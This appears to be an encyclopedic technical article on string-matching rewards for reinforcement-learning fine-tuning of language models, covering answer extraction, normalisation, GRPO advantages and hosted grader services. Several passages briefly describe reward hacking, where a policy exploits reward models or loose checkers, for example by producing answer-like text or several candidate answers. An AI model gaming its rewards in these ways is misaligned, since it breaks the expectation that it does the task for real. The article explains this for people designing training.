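# String-matching rewards for fine-tuning language models

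## How a string match becomes a training reward

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model already trained on a large body of text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A string-matching reward is one of the simplest ratings. A program compares all or part of the response with a stored correct answer and returns one number if they match and another if they don't. Developers use such rewards mainly for problems with short, definite answers, especially in mathematics.

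### From a response to a number

GSM8K is a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The dataset stores a worked solution that ends in 72, which is the *reference answer*. The model in training is the *policy*, and the full text it writes for the prompt, including its reasoning, is its *response*.

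The program that turns a response into a reward is the *answer checker* (many papers call it a rule-based verifier). Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04* has a complete one in a few lines of Python. Suppose the policy writes that half of 48 is 24, that 48 and 24 make 72, and closes with `\boxed{72}`, the typesetting command that the prompt tells it to put around its answer. The checker then does four things:

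1. *Extraction.* It searches the response for boxed expressions and keeps the contents of the last one, here the string "72". If there is no box, it returns 0 at once.
2. *Normalisation.* It deletes commas and surrounding spaces from the extracted string and from the reference answer, so that "1,072" and "1072" become the same string.
3. *Comparison.* It tests whether the two strings are now identical. This kind of test is an *exact match*.
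4. *Reward.* It returns 1.0 if they are identical and 0.0 if they aren't.

Nothing else in the response affects the reward, which would still be 1.0 if the sentence about halving 48 were wrong or missing.

Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the documentation of a commercial tuning service, describes the same design in two stages. The first parses the response with a search pattern and, again, keeps the last match. The second scores the parsed text by exact match, partial match (which succeeds if the reference string occurs anywhere in the parsed text) or another search pattern. The customer chooses the method and sets one reward for right answers and one for wrong ones, both between −1 and 1. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the verdict in the general case as a deterministic function of the prompt, the response and the reference answer.

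A deterministic checker can still be wrong. If the policy writes `\boxed{72 clips}`, the tutorial's checker compares "72 clips" with "72" and returns 0. This is a *false negative*, a correct answer that the checker rejects. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. For example, Google Cloud's partial match would accept "172" because it contains "72". *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. If a checker accepts 90 answers, all correct, and rejects another 10 that were also correct, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.9.

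Under these definitions, a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning is not a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of checker errors, points out that this is a choice, because a lucky 72 is also an error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

### Imitation and learned reward models

Supervised fine-tuning, the more familiar method, trains a model to imitate a reference text by raising the probability of each token in it. For Natalia's problem, the text would be a written solution, and the model would learn its wording and order of steps along with its arithmetic. With a string-match reward, the policy writes its own solution, and a response that computes 48 × 1.5 gets the same reward as one that adds 48 and 24, because both reach 72.

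*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm GRPO, describes several training methods as multiplying the gradient of a text's log-probability (roughly, the change to the model's parameters that makes the text more likely) by a coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning uses texts that people selected, with a coefficient of 1. Rejection sampling fine-tuning samples the model's own responses, discards those with wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the rest. GRPO also uses the model's own responses, but its coefficient can be negative, which makes a response less likely. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat the version of rejection sampling that draws new responses from the current model, and the report attributes this to GRPO's varying positive and negative coefficients. However, the comparison is confounded because the GRPO runs used scores from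 a learned model, while the rejection-sampling runs used a rule that checks the answer.

A learned reward model is a second neural network that takes a response and outputs a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it typically learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It needs no reference answer, so it can score an essay or a piece of advice, where a string match has nothing to compare. But a policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses by finding responses that score well without being good, which is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had observed reward hacking during large-scale training and because retraining the reward model would take extra resources. A string match has no parameters to retrain, and its rules stay the same throughout training, but a policy can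 still find gaps in them.

### The advantage in a group of eight

A string comparison provides no gradient to train on, because a small change to the policy's parameters can't make "71" slightly more equal to "72". The trainer instead uses the reward to weight a response that the policy has already written, and algorithms differ in how they compute that weight from the reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) weighs a response against others for the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), the checker scores them all, and a response with reward *r* receives the *advantage*

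A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Take eight responses to Natalia's problem. Three match the reference answer, five don't, and the checker makes no mistakes. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The matches lie 0.625 above the mean and the misses 0.375 below it, so the squared deviations add up to 3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375² = 1.875. Dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each match therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each miss −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight, as the usual estimate from a sample does, would arrive at +1.21 and −0.72.)

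The three positive and five negative advantages sum to zero, as advantages do in any group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general values for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share *p* of the group matches, each match gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each miss gets −√(p/(1−p)). A match therefore gets a larger advantage when matches are rarer. In a group of eight with a single match, the match gets +2.65 and each of the seven misses gets −0.38.

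The trainer then assigns each response's advantage to every token in it and adjusts the policy so that tokens with positive values become more likely and tokens with negative values less likely. If a response halves 48 correctly but then makes an addition error, the update makes the correct halving less likely along with the error. To keep the changes small, the algorithm also uses a clipping rule, which limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty called the KL term, which keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself.

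*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives a group's combined update exactly for rewards of 1 and 0, leaving aside clipping and the KL term. With *k* matches among *G* responses, the update points from the average wrong response towards the average right one, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G−k))/G. In a group of eight, this factor is 0.33 for one match, 0.48 for three, and peaks at 0.50 for four. It is lower for one match because that response, despite its large advantage, is only one of the eight.

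Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. It gives more weight to prompts for which nearly all responses receive the same reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits this step. Without it, the factor in Bay and Yearick's terms becomes the square of the standard deviation, 0.23 for three matches and 0.11 for one, so a prompt that the policy rarely solves gets less weight.

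### Groups without a gradient

If all eight responses match, or all eight miss, every reward equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, setting the advantages to zero or skipping the group. The policy learns nothing about the problem from such a group. If the training objective has a KL term, that term still acts, but it only pulls the policy back towards its earlier copy.

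Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, a group of size *G* is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a group of eight, this is about 2% at *p* = 3/8 but 66% at *p* = 0.95. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and got 44% for groups of eight. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports zero-variance groups in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps in a GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, also with eight responses per group. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that an improving policy solves more of its problems nearly every time, but the count alone doesn't establish that.

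A policy that almost never succeeds also gives the trainer almost nothing to work with. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured this on a one-billion-parameter model that had no instruction training. With a bare instruction in the prompt, 0.08% of its GSM8K responses were correct, and a group of eight would be all wrong with probability 0.994. With the same checker but three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 18.3% before any training, and about 80% of groups provided a training signal. In Thinking Machines Lab's ten-step demonstration, which falls between these two cases, the policy got between 3% and 9% of responses right, and the program skipped half to three quarters of the groups.

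This is where the contrast with imitation costs something. A written solution teaches a model even if the model could never have produced it. A string match can only select among responses that the policy already writes now and then. (Since the signal depends on a split verdict, a single checker error can also create one in a group that ought to have none.)

### Paying 1 and 0, or 1 and −1

Google Cloud's examples give a reward of 1.0 for a right answer and −1.0 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, this has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0, provided the match is the only reward. The table shows the three-match group again under three reward scales. Its last column shows the results when the trainer subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

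| Reward for match / miss | Group mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantage | Mean subtracted only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 0 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.625 / −0.375 |
| 1 / −1 | −0.25 | 0.968 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +1.25 / −0.75 |
| 10 / 0 | 3.75 | 4.84 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +6.25 / −3.75 |

To convert rewards from one scale to another, you multiply each by a positive number *a* and add a constant *b*. The constant shifts the rewards and their mean equally, so it drops out of the numerator. The factor *a* multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Thinking Machines Lab's loop omits the division, so *a* remains and makes the update larger. Even then it may matter little, because the widely used optimiser Adam, as Hou notes, is insensitive to a constant rescaling of the gradient.

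The equivalence fails once there is a second reward. Many recipes add a *format reward* for putting the answer in the requested place, whether or not it is correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, was trained with equally weighted accuracy and format rewards. Suppose the format reward is 1 for good format and 0 for bad, and that three of eight responses are right and well formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. If a match scores 1 and a miss 0, the badly formatted response has an advantage of −1.89. If a miss scores −1 instead, its advantage is −1.46, because correctness now counts twice as much as format. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with several rewards, shows that rescaling the individual rewards before adding them can even reverse which of two responses ranks higher. Normalising each reward separately before adding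 them restores the equivalence.

### Where the method comes from

Rewards based on matching an answer are older than today's chat models. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to translate questions into short programs, which an interpreter ran against Freebase, a large database of facts. The training data contained questions and answers but no programs. The reward was the F1 score between the program's output and the stored answer, which combines precision and recall, so a partly correct list of names earned part of the reward. The paper describes two problems that are still familiar. First, rewarded programs were so improbable at the start that reinforcement learning alone converged slowly and often got stuck, so the researchers had to search for programs with correct outputs and train the network to imitate them. Second, some programs were "spurious",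 meaning they produced the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a program might look up a person's place of birth when the question asks for the place of death, and be correct because the two are the same.

In mathematics, string matching was first used to grade tests. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) presented 12,500 competition problems whose answers are unique after normalisation, so that exact match could replace metrics such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), though their verifiers were learned models that ranked candidate solutions rather than string matchers. Su and colleagues found that answers average 1 word in GSM8K's test set and 1.3 in MATH's. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language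 Models* (2022) used a full grading pipeline that searched the response for a fixed closing phrase, normalised what followed, and compared it with the reference answer in SymPy, a computer-algebra library.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to fine-tune an open model, gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to the practice of using a grade as a reward. In RLVR, a verification function replaces the reward model. For GSM8K and MATH, the paper listed this check as an exact match against the extracted answer. Earlier work, which the paper cites, had already used answer matching to train mathematical skill. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm older than GRPO that trains a second network to predict how well a response will score. Earlier that year, *DeepSeekMath* had used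 GRPO with a learned reward model, although that model's training data came from rule-based judgements of the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with verifiable rewards in January 2025, and its results in mathematics and coding made the combination popular. Gupta and Joshi (October 2026) find that most open reasoning models were trained with RLVR.

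## Finding the answer inside the response

If extraction picks the wrong part of a correct response, even a perfect comparison will reject the response. *Tulu 3* reported in 2024 that the extraction method alone could change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran extractors copied from public code on identical outputs and measured the improvement from reinforcement learning under each one. For the same pair of models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest improvements differed by a median of 15 points. The median was still 9.6 points after excluding two extractors that look for a line the prompts never requested.

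### Where the rules look

The simplest rule is to treat the whole response as the answer. Google Cloud's tuning service does this unless the customer sets a pattern. An exact match then succeeds only if the policy writes the answer and nothing else, so it suits prompts that ask for one word but fails when the policy shows its working. A partial match can reward a wrong answer. In Natalia's problem, a policy could reach 72, subtract 24 by mistake and conclude with 48, and still get the full reward because "72" occurs in the text. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, notes that a final value such as 42 may appear dozens of times in the earlier reasoning, sometimes by coincidence.

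Most checkers therefore look for a marker, or failing that, for text that resembles an answer. The table shows nine extractors that Lyu copied from six public code repositories. (Four hash signs are the marker that precedes the answer in GSM8K's stored solutions.)

| Extractor | What it reads | What it returns if nothing matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH evaluation code | the last box | nothing |
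| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | the whole response |
| simple-evals, multiple choice | the first "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D | nothing |
| simple-evals, mathematics | the rest of the line after the first "Answer:" | nothing |
| lm-evaluation-harness, strict | the first number after "####" | usually the string "[invalid]" |
| lm-evaluation-harness, flexible | the last number-like run of characters | "[invalid]" or a run of punctuation |
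| verl, strict | the first number after "####" | nothing |
| verl, flexible | the last run of digits, points or commas, other than a bare point | nothing or "." |
| Qwen2.5-Math | several places in turn, ending with the last number; for some multiple-choice tests, a letter standing alone | an empty string or, on items keyed A to E, the response's own text |

A checker can misread an answer even when the line begins with "Answer:". NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers, gives a short pattern for multiple-choice questions that matches the word "answer", a colon and a single letter. It extracts B from "Answer: B" but finds nothing in "\*\*Answer:\*\* B", because the asterisks used for bold come between the colon and the letter. (NVIDIA's full multiple-choice checker also has patterns that allow for this.) From "Answer: I think B", it extracts the letter I. The guide's code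 then checks the letter against the allowed options, so if these run from A to D, "I" is treated as a missing answer instead of a wrong one. That check doesn't catch the error in "Answer: A closer look favours C", where the article "A" is read as option A.

Taking the last number as the answer only requires the policy to write a number. But the rule extracts 2 rather than 72 from "Natalia sold 72 clips in 2 months". It can also capture punctuation. According to Lyu's description of verl's flexible rule, "She sold 72." yields "72." with its full stop, and an exact match fails unless normalisation removes the full stop.

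Single letters are just as easy to match by accident. If the response doesn't contain "answer is" or "choice is", Qwen2.5-Math's letter rule takes the last standalone letter from A to E, ignoring case. It therefore reads a response that ends "so this is a river" as choosing option A. Lyu found a similar error when using Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor, which returned the whole response when there was no box. Lyu's scoring then compared the first character with the correct option, so a response that began with the word "Answer" counted as A. Scoring whole responses this way gave credit to 6.99% of outputs from models before reinforcement learning and 4.61% of outputs from their trained successors. The original training code doesn't have this fault because it applies the function only to a box inside answer tags.

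### Tags and line breaks

For prompts that ask for the final answer between `<ans>` tags, Google Cloud documents this regular expression, or search pattern:

`.*<ans>(.*?)</ans>`

A dot stands for any character and a star for any number of repetitions. The opening `.*` is *greedy*, meaning that it takes as much text as it can and gives characters back only until the rest of the pattern fits. Suppose the policy writes on one line:

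`<ans>70</ans> No, 48 + 24 is <ans>72</ans>`

The prefix first matches the whole line, then backtracks to the last `<ans>` that has a closing tag after it. The part in parentheses is *non-greedy*, meaning it matches as little text as possible, so it stops at the next `</ans>` and captures "72". Without the prefix, a search from the left would capture "70".

In most regular-expression software, however, a dot doesn't match a line break unless the programmer sets a flag, so the greedy prefix can't extend past the end of its line. If the two answers are on separate lines, an ordinary search returns the first match, "70". With the same pattern, Google Cloud would still return "72" because it keeps the last match.

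The pattern can also fail when there is a line break inside the tags. If the policy puts 72 on its own line between the tags, the non-greedy part can't match the line break, so the pattern doesn't match that answer. If an earlier tagged answer fits on one line, the extractor returns that one instead, even under the last-match rule. In many systems, starting the pattern with `(?s)` solves both problems by letting the dot match line breaks, but normalisation then has to strip the breaks from the captured string.

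### One half in a box

LaTeX, the typesetting language that supplies the `\boxed{}` command, also uses braces inside formulas. A policy that answers "one half" will often write `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, so a search pattern must identify which of the three closing braces ends the box.

| Method | Pattern | Extracted string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbid braces inside the box | `\\boxed\{([^{}]*)\}` | nothing |
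| Take as little as possible | `\\boxed\{(.*?)\}` | `\frac{1` |
| Take as much as possible | `\\boxed\{(.*)\}` | `\frac{1}{2}`, if no other closing brace follows on the line |
| Count braces | a short program | `\frac{1}{2}` |

The first pattern matches `\frac` and then fails, because the next character is an opening brace and the pattern allows only a closing one. The second stops at the first closing brace, which ends the numerator. The third extracts this answer correctly, but if the policy adds "which equals `\frac{2}{4}`" on the same line, the match extends to the end of the second fraction.

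A brace counter starts at 1 after the box's opening brace, adds 1 for each further opening brace and subtracts 1 for each closing brace. For this answer, the count rises to 2 at the start of the numerator and returns to 1 at its end, does the same for the denominator, and reaches 0 at the brace that closes the box. The program returns the text between the box's opening and closing braces. NVIDIA publishes a parser of this kind, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) and *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) each include one.

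With either of the first two patterns, every response that boxes this fraction normally scores 0, and a group containing only such responses provides no training signal. The non-greedy pattern can also produce false positives. If a checker uses it to extract the reference answer from the box in a worked solution, the reference also becomes `\frac{1`, so a response of one third matches a reference of one half.

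### Several marked answers

A response may contain more than one marked answer, because the policy boxed an intermediate result or revised its answer. NVIDIA's guide advises using the last marked answer to avoid scoring an intermediate result, but its own multiple-choice example takes the first "Answer:", as simple-evals does. If the policy writes "Answer: B", finds a mistake and ends with "Answer: C", the example code scores B. Taking the first marked answer can help when a model without instruction training solves the problem and then continues with a new one it made up, because the last marked answer then belongs to the wrong question.

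Verma's extractor accepts a response only if it contains exactly one box. A policy that boxes 24 for May and then 72 for the total gets no credit, although the last-box rule would accept it. A single box can also be ambiguous. The scorer in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) takes the last box but, for problems with whole-number answers, rejects ambiguous multiple answers. A policy therefore can't earn credit by giving several candidate answers, which a looser checker could reward.

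### Strict extraction or a fallback

*Strict extraction* gives a score of 0 when the requested marker is missing or malformed. A *fallback* rule instead searches the rest of the text. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for four things in order: a number after "####", a boxed answer, the phrase "the answer is", and the last standalone number. This left fewer than 0.1% of responses without a readable answer.

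That figure measures how often the extractor returned something, which is easy when the last step accepts any number. Verma warns that a last-number fallback can appear to work almost 100% of the time while returning numbers from the middle of a calculation.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* reports a similar recovery rate, 99.2%, with a more careful sequence of extraction steps. The first step looks for a labelled box under each problem's heading, and the last resort is to collect all the boxes and assign them to problems by position. If the policy did not box its first answer, that last step would assign the second problem's answer to the first problem and shift the rest too.

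Verma argues for strictness because a reward based on guesses can be gamed, since the policy may learn to produce text that merely resembles an answer. The book supports this argument with an evaluation of a Qwen3 model on GSM8K, the first version of which allowed 512 tokens per response. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before answering, and it used all its tokens before reaching the boxed answer. The fallback pattern then picked up an intermediate number, which made the model look broken. Verma doesn't report the score, describing it only as misleading and low.

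The second version allowed 2,048 tokens, switched thinking mode off and read only boxed answers. It also ran the untrained base model through the same script. The trained model scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference of two answers out of 200, which Verma treats as noise.

The correction changed the token limit, the thinking mode and the extraction rule together, so it doesn't show how much damage the fallback did. A strict extractor with a 512-token limit would also have scored the unfinished responses as 0, but the developers would have seen missing boxes in the log instead of plausible wrong numbers and could have found the cause sooner. For the same reason, NVIDIA recommends recording both the extracted answer and whether extraction succeeded. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* reports that most of the failures on MATH came from missing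 final boxes rather than errors in parsing the mathematics.

A fallback is useful because strict extraction can fail a model that knows the answer. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video–Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on questions about videos. On a test about colliding objects, a parser could read every response from both. All of the responses after supervised fine-tuning followed the requested format exactly, but only 0.44% of the GRPO models' responses did, so a checker that required the format would have rejected almost all of them.

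On NExT-QA, a test with real-world videos, the more lenient parser could read 89.67% of the GRPO responses and 99.89% of the supervised ones. GRPO scored 7.89 points lower than the supervised method when unreadable responses counted as wrong. On questions where both methods gave readable responses, GRPO scored 0.75 points higher, but the interval for that difference included zero. This second comparison doesn't settle which method answers questions better, because dropping unreadable responses may also remove harder questions.

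Strict extraction therefore makes more sense in training than in comparing finished models. During training, the policy can learn to put its answer in the box, so a strict rule may make fewer errors over time, whereas a rule that guesses which part of the response is the answer can keep rewarding accidental matches. A finished model can't adapt to the test, so a strict score combines what it knows with how well it follows the format. An exception is a policy that rarely uses the box at the start of training, since strict extraction may leave it with too few rewards to learn from.

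### Responses cut off before the end

Training software limits the length of a response, and a *truncated* response, one that reaches the limit, may stop before its final answer. The extraction rule determines what the checker then returns. If the text breaks off inside a second box, NVIDIA's parser starts at that box, its brace count never reaches 0, and it returns nothing. Google Cloud's tag pattern skips an unclosed final tag and matches an earlier, complete answer. A last-number rule returns whichever number the policy wrote last, possibly only its first digits.

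Reasoning models can also write a correct answer inside reasoning that they never finish. TRL, a library of training code, has a reward function for this case, documented on Mintlify. It scores only what follows the marker that closes the reasoning. In the documentation's example, the policy boxes the correct answer, one third, but the closing marker is missing, so the reward is 0.0. The policy might still have revised that answer. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* instead scores a response that reaches the output limit on whatever final answer is available.

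Giving truncated responses a reward of zero also favors shorter responses. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which about a tenth of responses exceeded early in training. The paper acknowledges that this may select against long responses even when their reasoning is useful, and the policy produced fewer overlong responses as training continued. Truncation also caused most of the unrecovered answers in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, which describes it as a useful incentive to budget tokens. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) deliberately encourages shorter responses by giving a reward of 1 only if the response is correct and no longer than a fixed threshold.

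The alternative is to leave truncated responses out of the update, which is called *overlong filtering*. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared filtering with a negative reward for truncated responses when training on mathematics. Filtering helped in the first stage, which had a limit of 8,000 tokens, because the paper found that penalizing truncated responses there added a lot of noise. In the last stage, at 32,000 tokens, training without the filter gave better results and shorter responses. One plausible reason is that a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, while a response that still has no answer after 32,000 tokens is more likely to have gone wrong.

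TRL also offers a penalty that grows gradually with response length, taken from the DAPO training recipe. With a limit of 100 tokens and a margin of 20, a response of 80 tokens loses nothing, one of 90 loses 0.5, and one of 110 loses 1.

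## Comparing the extracted answer with the reference

After extraction, the checker has to determine whether the resulting short string means the same thing as the reference answer. NVIDIA advises developers to use the narrowest rule that captures every valid answer. For a multiple-choice letter, that rule is an exact string match. Numbers are harder to compare because a policy may write one half as "1/2", "0.5" or `\frac{1}{2}`.

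The table applies twelve comparisons to seven extracted strings, with "1/2" as the reference answer. "1/2", "1/2.", "0.5" and `\frac{1}{2}` are all correct. "11/2" is wrong, and "1/2 or 1/3" should fail because it gives two values. "2/4" is correct unless the question asks for lowest terms.

| Comparison | `1/2` | `1/2.` | `0.5` | `\frac{1}{2}` | `2/4` | `11/2` | `1/2 or 1/3` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
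| Identical strings | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Identical, ignoring case | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Normaliser for ordinary text | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Minerva-style normaliser | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek-Math-style normaliser | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Containment | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Search pattern `\b1/2\b` | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
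| Search pattern `^1/2\.?$` | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Exact match on a JSON field | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Exact match, then decimals within a tolerance | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Decimals and fractions within a tolerance | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Symbolic equivalence | yes | depends on the parser | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A looser rule doesn't always accept more correct answers. Containment accepts both wrong strings and still rejects "0.5".

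### Identical strings and letter case

An exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer unless the stored reference is wrong or extraction picked up the right string by accident. But it rejects a correct answer that differs from the reference only by a space, a full stop or a typographic minus sign in place of a hyphen. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a probability problem with the reference answer 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal. The exact match rejected it, and a numeric check accepted it.

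Ignoring case lets "paris" match "Paris" and "b" match "B". It doesn't help compare fractions, and it creates false matches when case changes the meaning. For example, "CO" (carbon monoxide) would match "Co" (cobalt), and "5 MW" would match "5 mW", though the first is a billion times as much power.

### What normalisers delete and rewrite

A match after normalisation wrongly accepts an answer whenever the rules erase a difference that matters.

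NVIDIA's normaliser for short text answers follows the conventions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It converts text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. This makes "The Beatles." match "Beatles". In mathematics, the same rules would turn "1/2" into "12" and "-5", typed with a hyphen, into "5". They would also break multiple-choice grading, because they would delete the answer "A" as an article and a blank answer would then match it. NVIDIA uses these rules only for text questions and advises developers to remove only differences defined as irrelevant to the task.

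Mathematical checkers have their own rules. One family takes its name from Minerva, the model in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains the version used with the DAPO training recipe. In order, it does the following:

1. It keeps only the text after the last equals sign.
2. It deletes spaces, the articles "a" and "an", and about two dozen units and counted nouns, including "hours", "minutes", "dollars", "cents" and "students".
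3. If the answer contains a pair of dollar signs, which mark mathematics in LaTeX, it keeps only what lies between them. It also removes commands such as `\text{}` and `\overline{}` but keeps their contents.
4. It completes shorthand, so that `\frac12` becomes `\frac{1}{2}`.
5. It deletes commas if all the other characters are digits.

The list of nouns includes "childrentickets", which is "children tickets" after the deletion of spaces and presumably comes from one particular problem.

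A second family of rules comes from the code released with *DeepSeekMath*. The version in *answer extraction*, a file of grading code on Hugging Face, deletes final full stops, the bracket-sizing commands `\left` and `\right`, and a `\text{}` command at the end of an answer. It rewrites `\dfrac`, a larger way of printing a fraction, as `\frac`, and turns a fraction of two whole numbers such as "1/2" into `\frac{1}{2}`. Because of that last rule, this version accepts `\frac{1}{2}` in the table above, while the Minerva-style rules don't.

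The two programs produce different strings from the same answers:

| Answer | After the Minerva-style rules | After the DeepSeek-Math-style rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `x = 5` | `5` | `x=5` |
| `5.0` | `5.0` | `5` |
| `\dfrac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` |
| `2 hours` | `2` | `2hours` |
| `72 clips` | `72clips` | `72clips` |
| `1 1/2` | `11/2` | `\frac{11}{2}` |
| `1, 2` | `12` | `1,2` |
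| `0.\overline{3}` | `0.3` | `0.\overline{3}` |
| `2\cdot 3` | `2\cdot3` | `23` |

Natalia's "72 clips" still fails under both programs because neither has a rule for "clips". "1 hour" also fails under the Minerva-style rules because the list contains only "hours".

Other rules change the value of an answer. Both programs turn one and a half into eleven halves by deleting the space in "1 1/2". The Minerva-style rules turn the pair "1, 2" into twelve and the recurring decimal 0.333… into 0.3. They also reduce both "x >= 5" and "x <= 5" to "5", and "2 hours" and "2 minutes" to the same string. The DeepSeek-Math-style rules delete the multiplication dot, so the product 2 · 3 matches the reference "23" but not "6".

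How much these collisions matter depends on the dataset. Deleting "hours" is mostly harmless if every reference is a whole number and the question specifies the unit. Two lines in *answer extraction* are also meant to remove quotation marks from the answer, but the code discards the result, so the quotation marks stay.

### Containment and search patterns

If the reference is "1/2", a containment check, which Google Cloud calls a partial match, accepts both "11/2" and "not 1/2" because each contains the reference. False matches are most likely with short references, which occur inside many longer strings. If a dataset row has an empty reference by mistake, every response passes, because every string contains the empty string. If a developer swaps the two inputs, the checker tests whether the reference contains the answer, and a policy can pass by writing just "1".

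A regular expression can restrict where a match occurs. In `\b1/2\b`, the symbol `\b` marks a boundary between a word character (a letter, a digit or an underscore) and anything else. The pattern rejects "11/2" because there is no such boundary between the two ones, but it accepts "-1/2" because there is one between the minus sign and the 1. It also accepts "1/2 or 1/3" because it ignores the rest of the string.

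The pattern `^1/2\.?$` fixes this by matching only the whole string, with an optional full stop at the end. It correctly rejects "11/2", "-1/2" and "1/2 or 1/3", but it is little more than an exact match, so the developer has to add "0.5" by hand if that should also be accepted.

### The operations in hosted services

Several companies offer reinforcement learning as a service and let customers pick a comparison from a list. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a *string check* with four operations. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the same four for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

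| | OpenAI and Azure | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output equals the reference | `eq` | `EXACT_MATCH` |
| Output differs from the reference | `ne` | no separate operation |
| Output contains the reference | `like` | `PARTIAL_MATCH` |
| Output contains the reference, ignoring case | `ilike` | no separate operation |
| Output matches a search pattern | no string-check operation | `REGEX_CONTAINS` |
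| Score | 0 or 1 | set by the customer, from −1 to 1 |

None of the four OpenAI operations tests for equality while ignoring case. A customer who uses `ilike` to match "paris" with "Paris" therefore also accepts "Paris or London". The `ne` operation returns 1 for everything except the reference, so it can discourage one forbidden output but can't measure correctness.

The customer uses templates to specify what OpenAI's grader compares. `{{ sample.output_text }}` stands for the policy's output, and `{{ item.reference_answer }}` stands for a field in the dataset row. The string check has no extraction step of its own, but if the customer requires output in JSON, a standard format for named fields, a template can select a single field, even a nested one.

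Google Cloud stores one or more named references with each prompt. Before comparing an answer with its reference, the service replaces a placeholder such as `{{references.concise_answer}}` with that prompt's value. It clips the customer's rewards for right and wrong answers to the permitted range, so the reward of 10 in *Tulu 3* would become 1.

When a placeholder inserts a reference into a search pattern, special characters in the reference can change what the pattern matches. Google Cloud's example inserts "Yes" to make `.*Yes.*`, which works because "Yes" has no special characters. If the service inserts "0.5" the same way, the dot stands for any character, so the pattern also matches "0/5" and "1085". Inserting "(1,2)" between anchors to make `^(1,2)$` would match "1,2" but not "(1,2)", because parentheses in a pattern only group characters. A customer could avoid this by storing a second,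 escaped version of each reference, such as `0\.5`, for use in patterns.

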